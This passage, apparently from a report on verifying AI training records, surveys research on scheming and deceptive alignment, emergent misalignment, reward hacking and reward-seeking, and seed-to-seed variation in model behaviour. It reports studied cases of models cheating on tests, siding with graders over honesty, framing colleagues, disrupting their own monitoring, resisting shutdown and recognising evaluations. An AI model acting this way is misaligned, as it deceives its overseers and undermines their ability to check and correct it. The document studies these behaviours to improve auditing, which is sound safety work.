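Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that developers tell a "training story" that describes the kind of model they want and explains why training should produce it instead of one that merely behaves the same way. A training certificate doesn't include that explanation.

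In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argued that there are reasons to expect the opposite, one of which is simplicity. A model whose goal is exactly what its developers want must store a full description of that goal, which could be long. A schemer can store a very short goal, such as "more gold coins", and work out what the developers want whenever it needs to. If the developers' wishes become more complicated, the first model's description gets longer but the schemer's does not. If gradient descent favours solutions with short descriptions, it will favour the schemer.

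Hubinger's other argument is about the order in which a model learns. Early in training, it picks up rough substitutes for the intended goal. One agent, for example, learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. The model also learns about the world, eventually including how its own training works. If that happens while its substitutes are still rough, it can immediately do better by working out what training rewards and doing that. From then on, the substitutes no longer affect its score, so training stops correcting them.

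Both arguments assume that training is so varied that the model has to fully understand what the developers want. Hubinger also concedes that a schemer needs more computation, because it has to reason from its own goal to good behaviour. But developers build larger models because more computation helps, so Hubinger doesn't expect this requirement to prevent scheming.

The size of the effect is unknown. Hubinger measures it in bits, each of which halves the chance of getting the intended model. At 10 bits the chance would be about 1 in 1,000, and developers might overcome those odds with modest changes. At 10,000 bits it would be about 1 in 10^3,010.

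Joe Carlsmith examined these arguments at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023) and put the probability of scheming at 25%, assuming that developers use baseline methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme.

### The counting argument

The counting argument in Carlsmith's report is that a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. There are therefore "more" schemers, and other things being equal, training should produce one. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. According to *counting arguments in ai safety*, people make the same kind of argument about all the goals a superintelligent system might have, since few of them are compatible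 with human survival.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* with a parallel argument that reaches a false conclusion. Networks trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition learn to answer new sums. But about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the examples, and almost all of them give wrong answers to other sums, so a counting argument would imply that the networks memorise the examples and fail on everything else.

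The bad solutions are often close to the good ones. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fit their training data but fail on new data. These networks scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training produced a nearby network that scored 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope also argue that a model learns many habits for different situations, and that a "goal" is a label people give to the resulting pattern, not a separate thing inside the model. They add that even an explicit internal objective might not lead to scheming. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to cause a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it would pick something absurd, such as cleaning the room forever without operating. It would not blackmail the hospital's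 managers, because the classifier didn't learn to rate that as safe.

The addition example is a convincing reply to any argument that only counts functions. It helps less in choosing among the software agent's three goals, because an agent with any of them would pass new tests of the same kind. A verifier can infer from success on new examples that the model hasn't just memorised its answers, but not why it passes. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that nobody knows which learned patterns will dominate in situations very different from training.

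### Counting weights instead

Defenders of the counting argument reply that one should count settings of the weights, not functions. Many settings can produce the same function, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others.

There is good evidence that this is a better way to count. In 2018, Valle-Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs. Simple functions, such as "always answer no", came up again and again. Such a network can face 128 different inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions. If all were equally likely, a billion draws would almost certainly not produce the same one twice.

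In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2021), Mingard and colleagues then asked whether training has the same preference. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the batch-by-batch training described earlier. They estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would give particular answers on new data, and compared this with how often training led to those answers. The two probabilities were closely correlated, so the specifics of gradient descent seemed to matter less than how many weight settings produce each function.

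This helps explain why the network learns to add. Only a tiny share of the functions that fit the training data generalise, but they probably occupy most of the weight settings that fit. By the same reasoning, training would be more likely to produce a schemer if schemers occupied more weight settings than honest models, but nobody has measured whether they do. The experiments also used small networks on simple tasks, which is very different from training a language model in several stages.

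### What singular learning theory adds

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory makes "how many weight settings" precise. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, describes how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as the allowed error decreases. If V(ε) is the volume of weight settings whose error is within ε of the best possible, then for small ε, V(ε) is roughly proportional to ε^λ, ignoring logarithmic factors. A lower λ means that more weight settings are almost as good as the best one.

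In the one-weight model from earlier, the error is (2w − 6)². To make the maximum error 100 times smaller, w must be 10 times closer to 3, so λ is 1/2. A model with two weights, each of which must be exactly right, has λ = 1. If a two-weight model instead predicts y as a × b × x, any pair with a × b = 3 fits perfectly, such as 1 and 3 or 2 and 1.5. The good settings then form a curve instead of a point, so λ is again 1/2, and by this measure the model is no more complex than the one with a single weight.

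The theory then predicts that if one chooses weights at random in proportion to how well they explain n examples, the most likely solution is the one with the lowest nL + λ ln n, where L is the average error per example, measured as a negative log-probability. Suppose solution A has L = 0.10 and λ = 50, and solution B has L = 0.09 and λ = 100. With 10,000 examples, A's total is 1,461 and B's is 1,821, so the simpler A is more likely. With 100,000 examples, the totals are 10,576 and 10,151, so B is more likely. A model might therefore switch solutions quite suddenly as the number of examples grows.

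If two goals lead to the same behaviour in training, L is the same and λ determines which is more likely. With a million examples, a difference of 1 in λ makes one solution about a million times as likely as the other. Researchers can estimate λ near a given set of weights, even in language models, but they would need the weights of both an honest model and a schemer to compare the two. The theory also describes random sampling, which gradient descent only resembles. The theory therefore identifies what a verifier would need to measure, but it can't yet be used to infer a model's goal from its training record.

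### Predicting goals by experiment

Alex Turner and others think developers can instil values without a complete theory. In their view, reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, so a model can learn to earn reward without caring about it. Parents also shape their children's values without a theory of how brains learn. Critics reply that children resemble their parents largely because they share genes and surroundings, which a language model lacks.

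Better support would come from showing that people can predict a model's goals from its training. Brown and Young (2026) tried this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using small agents that navigate mazes. They trained 298 agents, in one or two stages, to reach coloured shapes such as a red cross. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, often objects it had never seen in training, and recorded which one it reached first.

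The agents had consistent preferences. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, giving each object a score correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and values from the first stage of training persisted through the second.

Their method for predicting these preferences treats training as a series of simple adjustments. In a simplified version, training raises the values of the goal's features equally until they add up to a fixed level, say 4:

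1. The agent first trains on a red cross. "Red" and "cross" both rise from 0 to 2.
2. It then trains on a red diamond. "Red" already contributes 2, so "red" and "diamond" each need to rise by only 1. The values are now 3 for red, 2 for cross and 1 for diamond.
3. Offered a black cross and a black diamond, the agent prefers the cross. If it reaches either, the formula gives a 73% chance that it will be the cross.

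An auditor who read only the last stage of the record would predict the diamond. The full method has 57 adjustable numbers, which Brown and Young fitted to the agents' behaviour. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, the method could still predict the preferences of agents trained in two. Its predictions were imperfect, and a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. Brown and Young also had to observe many agents first, which is impossible for a model that costs $100 million to train.

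### Harmless expectations, harmful models

Even experts have been badly wrong about how a known training recipe would affect a language model. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model sometimes gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of these questions, while the original model never did.

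In a 2026 follow-up, Soligo and colleagues noted that experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict this result. They found that a model can learn to give only the narrow kind of bad answer, but that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution. This is direct evidence of an inductive bias, in this case toward general misalignment.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) reported that reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating, can have a similar effect. One remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this exercise. This can reduce the damage, but Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that common remedies can leave the misalignment in place and hide it until a particular context triggers it. A verifier who sees such a remedy in the record should therefore test the model in contexts that resemble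 the original training.

### Learning to please the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model follows its developers' intentions or its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. If the model follows its grader, the two copies should behave differently, each doing what it believes the grader rewards.

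They applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
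| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In 14 coding tests, the late checkpoint also sided with the grader more often than the early one did, while its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising the average shift in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points.

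These checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 would behave. The test also can't distinguish a model whose final goal is high scores from one that pursues them as a means to another goal. In the software agent example, it could identify the model whose goal is to give users working software, but it couldn't tell the other two apart.

The effect may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, so both results may be right.

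Other researchers want to predict such changes instead of discovering them afterwards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, developed by biologists to describe natural selection, to track traits that the reward doesn't target. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's frequency equals the covariance between the trait and the reward, divided by the average reward. Suppose a model writes ten answers, four of which flatter the user, and the grader doesn't check for flattery. Three of the four flattering answers earn a reward of 1, but only two of the other six do. If training copies answers in proportion to their reward, the share of flattering answers will rise from 40% to 60%, because they earned three of the five rewards.

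Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which van der Weij and colleagues use to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

Training in more environments can favor reward-seeking over learning each environment's particular tricks. Suppose a model has 100,000 practice attempts. With one environment, it can use all of them to learn that environment's tricks. With 1,000 environments, it gets only 100 attempts in each, but working out what the grader rewards might help in all of them. *Physics of RL* studies a mathematical model of this effect, in which adding enough environments makes reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at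 the start. The result assumes that reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as ordinary skills. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic.

Varied training usually corrects crude substitutes for the intended goal, such as "run to the right", because moving the coin exposes the mistake. But a model that seeks reward will also go for the coin wherever it is. A verifier who sees a thousand different environments in the record can therefore worry less about crude substitutes but should probably worry more about reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as only one of a family of motivations that do very well in training, though it says their emergence is far from certain.

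### Data that shifts models in the intended direction

Training data can also change a model's dispositions in the expected direction. In January 2026, Tice and colleagues reported training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. More text about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while more text about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

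Earlier training also affects the outcome of reinforcement learning, because a model can only earn reward for behaviour that it tries. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores how a model's dispositions before reinforcement learning affect the result, including through "rich-get-richer" dynamics. A certificate that covers only the last stage of training would omit evidence about where those dispositions came from.

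So a verifier can make some reasonable predictions from the pretraining text, but only about averages. A score of 9% on a set of test questions doesn't show what the model would do with a rare opportunity to gain power.

### What an auditor can do with the record

The record is more useful for investigating the model's behaviour than for predicting it. If the model does something alarming, an auditor can look for the source in the training data. The simplest method is to search the data for phrases from the model's output. OLMoTrace does this for the OLMo models, finding exact matches among trillions of tokens within seconds. But a matching phrase didn't necessarily cause the behaviour, and the search will miss any cause that shares no words with the output.

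Influence functions estimate how a model's answer would change if a training example counted slightly more or less during training. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. When a model generated text saying it did not want to be shut down, many of the most influential passages were science-fiction stories about humanlike machines. But the method could miss relevant passages, because reversing the order of a passage's key phrases could reduce its estimated influence to almost nothing.

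Researchers test such methods by removing random parts of the data, retraining the model, and comparing the predicted changes with the real ones. They usually report a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Earlier methods often scored well below 0.5 on neural networks. Ilyas and Engstrom presented a method called MAGIC in 2025. It scored above 0.9 when they removed a small part of the data, in tests that included fine-tuning a language model with 2 billion parameters. Its accuracy falls when more data is removed.

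MAGIC works backwards through the whole training run, so it needs the exact data, data order, settings and random choices. Few outsiders have these for a commercial model, but a training certificate would require the trainer to record them all. Tracing a single behaviour takes at least as much computation as repeating the run, which is a problem for large models. The auditor also has to observe a behaviour before tracing it, so they would have nothing to trace in a schemer that has never misbehaved.

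An auditor can use the record to decide where to look for hidden behaviour, because it shows which situations never occurred in training. If every exit in a game was green, the auditor should test a grey one. The auditor can also count how often two possible goals would have earned different rewards. For example, if 2% of 4 million programming attempts faced a faulty test, then the model had a reason to please the grader instead of the user in 80,000 attempts. That would justify running the test by Højmark and colleagues on several checkpoints from the record. However, some models recognise such tests and adjust their answers. Højmark and colleagues tried to avoid this by changing the model's beliefs through fine-tuning instead of the prompt.

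Finally, the auditor can repeat the training with one part changed. Betley and colleagues did this to find out why training on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned. They kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user said it was for a computer security class. The misalignment disappeared, so it had depended on the apparent intention behind the code and not on the code alone.

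An auditor can often afford such an experiment for a fine-tuning stage, because they can start from the checkpoint just before it. They need to repeat both versions with several seeds, since two runs can also differ by chance. Each repetition of a leading model's pretraining would cost as much as the original, so an auditor would have to use a smaller model instead. The different results for o3 and Olmo 3 are a reason to be careful about applying the smaller model's results to the larger one.

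## How much the outcome varies from seed to seed

The same data, code and settings can produce a well-behaved model with one seed and a badly behaved one with another. A training recipe that doesn't fix the seed therefore describes a distribution of models, and a certificate for the recipe applies to the whole distribution.

In Agarwal's threshold model, the developer wanted every request riskier than 0.05 to go to a human. If the seed sets a starting threshold evenly distributed between 0 and 1, the final threshold is evenly distributed between 0 and 0.1. Half of the seeds then produce a flawed model, so certifying the recipe alone wouldn't show whether a particular model is good. If the certificate also includes the seed, anyone can compute the exact final threshold.

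### Equal scores, different rules

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small final layer that gives the answer. On new sentences similar to the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

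The researchers then used sentence pairs that expose a shortcut, assuming that the second sentence follows from the first whenever the first contains all its words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that some of the models use syntax while others mostly compare words. The training data was consistent with both rules, much as the green-exit game was consistent with two goals.

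D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave very differently on other kinds of data.

The team pretrained a larger BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. All 100 resulting models were about equally accurate at rating how similar two sentences were, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. They differed much more in their gender stereotypes. The correlation between how strongly a model associated a profession with women and the real share of women in that job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A model's accuracy was a poor predictor of its stereotypes. In a second task, models from the same pretraining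 run tended to have similar stereotypes, so pretraining had partly determined them.

### Repeated pretraining runs

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 pretraining runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average scores on skill tests were mostly stable. The exceptions were two of the ten runs at the largest size, in which the loss suddenly jumped and the final model was clearly worse. Even in the stable runs, models often disagreed on individual questions. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores for gender bias varied widely too, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests were unreliable.

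Such disagreements don't show up in the average loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of only about 0.008 across seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that PolyPythias models gave to each possible next word. The models first became more alike as they learned how common each word is, then grew apart as they learned to use context, even though all of them were getting better at predicting text. For rare words, they ended up further apart than they had been before training. This is a problem for a verifier, who worries most about rare situations.

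*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* measures a disposition directly, namely which disguised harmful requests a model refuses. The researchers trained three runs of each of 25 pretraining recipes, then put two copies of each run through the same safety training, which produced 150 one-billion-parameter models. They compared pairs of these models on each request.

| What the two models share | Correlation between their refusals |
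|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same recipe and seed, but separate pretraining runs | 0.844 |
| The same recipe, with different seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the recipe nor the run | 0.779 |

The second row comes from repeating one run of a single recipe twice with its original seed. The repeats were not bitwise reproducible, and they differed almost as much as runs with new seeds did.

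The recipe mattered more for how often a model gave in overall. It accounted for about 49% of the variation in that rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety training's seed for 19%, though these shares are uncertain. Someone comparing two recipes by testing one model from each would still have ranked them wrongly 23% of the time.

### Misaligned behaviour across seeds

Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated MacDiarmid and colleagues' reward-hacking experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. They first trained the models on invented documents that described ways to cheat, then ran reinforcement learning on programming tasks with exploitable tests. They used two seeds per model. Both sizes of Olmo learned to cheat with both seeds, but the misalignment that followed was less consistent:

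| Model | Seed | Frames a colleague | Disrupts its monitoring | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, 7 billion parameters | 1 | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo, 7 billion parameters | 2 | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo, 32 billion parameters | 1 | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo, 32 billion parameters | 2 | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

The averages are fairly close, but the individual behaviours differ a lot. Some of the difference may come from the choice of checkpoint, because Golechha and colleagues picked most checkpoints by hand, just after cheating peaked.

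Fine-tuning on harmless data can have uneven effects too. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two open models on ordinary questions and answers, with five seeds per setting. Safety got worse in every setting. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model fulfilled 73% or 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed and on randomness in generating the replies.

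Noise in the tests can look like variation between seeds. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 4.25%, 1.75% and 2.75% for three seeds after fine-tuning on insecure code. The interval around the first rate runs from 0.25% to 11.75%, so the seeds may not differ at all. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule rather than the seed and found much the same level of misalignment each time. The differences between runs shrank as the researchers asked more questions. The average level of this kind of misalignment may therefore depend mostly on the training recipe.

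Other behaviour depends on the run. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three reinforcement learning runs with the same reward but different seeds produced values of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for one behavioural effect. The effect varied more between these runs than between the two reward functions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model three times. All three versions reasoned in Greek every time, as intended, but the share of replies without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Changing the seed also affected the main score more than any change to the data or recipe did. The score's standard deviation across seeds was 4.4 points, although with only three runs the true value could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7.

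So researchers have measured how both skills and dispositions vary across seeds, but only dispositions that show up in ordinary tests. None of these experiments measured whether a model has a long-term goal of its own. The reward-seeking results for o3 came from one reinforcement learning run, so we can't tell how much another seed would have changed them.

### Does variation shrink in larger models?

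Next-word predictions vary less from seed to seed in larger models. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models' predictions became more alike again later in training, while those of the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found similar variation in a skill. They reset the last layers of two Qwen models to random values 80 times and retrained them on news text mixed with some multiple-choice questions. The 0.5-billion-parameter versions split into two groups, one that learned to answer in the required format and one that scored close to zero. All the 1.5-billion-parameter versions learned the format.

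In other cases, larger models varied as much or more. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a large image model 30 times. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points on ordinary photos but 1.9 points on photos with reduced contrast.

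The results on refusals are also discouraging. The correlation between two models was higher when they shared a pretraining run than when they shared only a recipe, by 0.204 for models with 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. This difference may keep falling as models grow, but a billion parameters is tiny compared with today's leading models.

### Testing the process instead of the model

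If a recipe produces a distribution of models, one can draw many models from it and count how many go wrong. Kalai (2025), in *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, proposed a more ambitious version of this. Adam Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, would vary the world in which the training takes place as well as the seed:

1. Researchers build many simulated worlds, each with its own training data and simulated people.
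2. They run the same training program in each world, which gives a new model each time.
3. Each model acts in its own world, and a short program decides whether it has failed, for example by taking control from the people there.
4. If too many models fail, the researchers reject the training program.

Testing the training program in many simulated worlds provides a statistical guarantee. If the worlds are independent draws from some distribution and the program doesn't fail in a large sample of them, it will probably not fail in another world drawn from the same distribution. Researchers can also let a simulation continue until a catastrophe, which they could never do in reality.

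The guarantee covers the real world only if the real world resembles a draw from that distribution. Kalai acknowledges this but argues that a broad range of worlds is still safer than a single simulation that might be wrong. Another advantage is that a model trained entirely on one simulated world's data has no other world to compare it with, so it may be less likely than a finished model to notice that it is being tested.

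The obvious difficulty is producing the training data. A leading model is trained on trillions of tokens, and someone would have to invent that much consistent text for every world. If existing language models wrote it, the worlds would all share those models' mistakes. Kalai presented the proposal as an idea that did not yet have a paper, and said that making it efficient would need more work.

### How many clean runs are enough

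The statistics are the same whether the runs use simulated worlds or only different seeds. If a share p of runs go wrong, the chance that n independent runs all turn out well is (1 − p)^n. With p = 26% and n = 10, this is about 5%. So if ten runs all turn out well, the failure rate could still be as high as about 26% at 95% confidence. For n runs, this upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The table also gives the total cost at $100 million per run.

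| Runs, all without failure | Failure rate still possible | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | $100 million |
| 3 | 63% | $300 million |
| 10 | 26% | $1 billion |
| 20 | 14% | $2 billion |
| 59 | Just under 5% | $5.9 billion |
| 299 | Just under 1% | $29.9 billion |

A single failure weakens the result considerably. One bad model in ten runs leaves a rate of up to 39% possible.

The runs must also be independent. A trainer could save money by pretraining once and repeating only the later stages 59 times, but for anything that pretraining determines, those runs would count as little more than one. In the refusal study, models from the same pretraining run had almost identical refusals.

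Fifty-nine full runs are affordable for small models but too expensive for the largest ones. According to the same study, another team pretrained ten models with 7 billion parameters, each using about 15,000 A100 chip-hours. At that rate, 1,000 chips could complete 59 runs in 37 days.

A developer could use smaller models as stand-ins, and there is some evidence that this works. *SimHack* (2026) presents a method for predicting when reward hacking will start in a reinforcement learning run, and its predictions carried over to models of a different size. But the researchers recommend it for comparing the risk of different recipes, not as an exact substitute for full training. In PolyPythias, patterns in the weights of smaller models helped identify the two bad runs at 410 million parameters. However, the method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and van der Wal and colleagues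 fitted its last stage to the same ten runs it was meant to predict.

Small models can also give the same result on every seed because they all lack some ability that larger models have. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of tiny models to add and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. Every one-layer model failed, while three-layer models succeeded on some runs and failed on others. The share of successes then rose gradually with model size. If scheming requires abilities that small models lack, 59 harmless small models would be no evidence about a model just large enough to scheme, and whether that model schemes might depend on the seed.

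### Whether anyone would notice a failure

Counting how many of 59 models went wrong requires someone to recognise a bad model. Nobody can do this reliably, which is why verifiers turned to certificates.

If the tests expose only a share d of the bad models, the limits in the table must be divided by d. If the tests catch half of them, 59 clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 10%. If they catch one in ten, the limit is about 50%, and if they catch one in twenty, the clean runs rule out almost nothing. Lamerton and Roger's auditors never detected the secret loyalty unless they knew the politician's name, so repeating the audits on more models without the name would only have produced more clean results.

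Kalai's simulations partly avoid this problem. The program that looks for failures has access to everything in the simulated world, so it can check whether the model took control without reading the model's intentions. It can also let simulated years pass, which gives a model that is waiting to take control time to act. But it cannot detect a model that would misbehave only in circumstances the simulation never produced, and someone still has to define failure well enough to write it as code.

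### Choosing among finished runs

The variation between seeds also determines how much a dishonest trainer gains by doing several runs and submitting the record of only one. If 5% of runs go wrong, a trainer who does 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one bad model (1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64). With 59 runs, the chance is 95%. Finding the flaw is also easier for the trainer than for the verifier, because the trainer knows which flaw it wants and can test for it directly.

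Among hundreds of seeds, Zhao and colleagues could find one with which a skill improved smoothly as models grew and another with which it appeared suddenly. By choosing which seed's results to publish, a researcher could have supported either side of the long-running debate over how skills emerge.

Even an honest trainer can raise the chance of deploying a schemer by discarding models that fail safety tests. Suppose that 5 of 100 runs produce a schemer that passes every test, and that 40 of the other 95 models fail for reasons unrelated to scheming. If the trainer discards those 40, schemers make up 5 of the remaining 60 models, so their share rises from 5% to 8.3%.

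The certificate therefore has to list every run and explain how the trainer chose among them, or the trainer has to commit to a single run before a procedure like the one described earlier fixes the seed. With a single run, the chance of a bad model stays at 5%. Fixing the seed isn't enough if the certificate allows a tolerance for differences between chips, because the trainer could repeat the run with the same seed on different machines and get a different model each time. Listing the runs works only if inspectors can find unreported ones.

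If a trainer has good reason to make several runs, it could use a public random number to choose which model to deploy. That would bring the chance of a bad model back to 5%, though the trainer might not get to deploy its best one. The trainer should be allowed to discard runs that plainly broke down, like the two at 410 million parameters, but it should set the rule for doing so before the first run starts.
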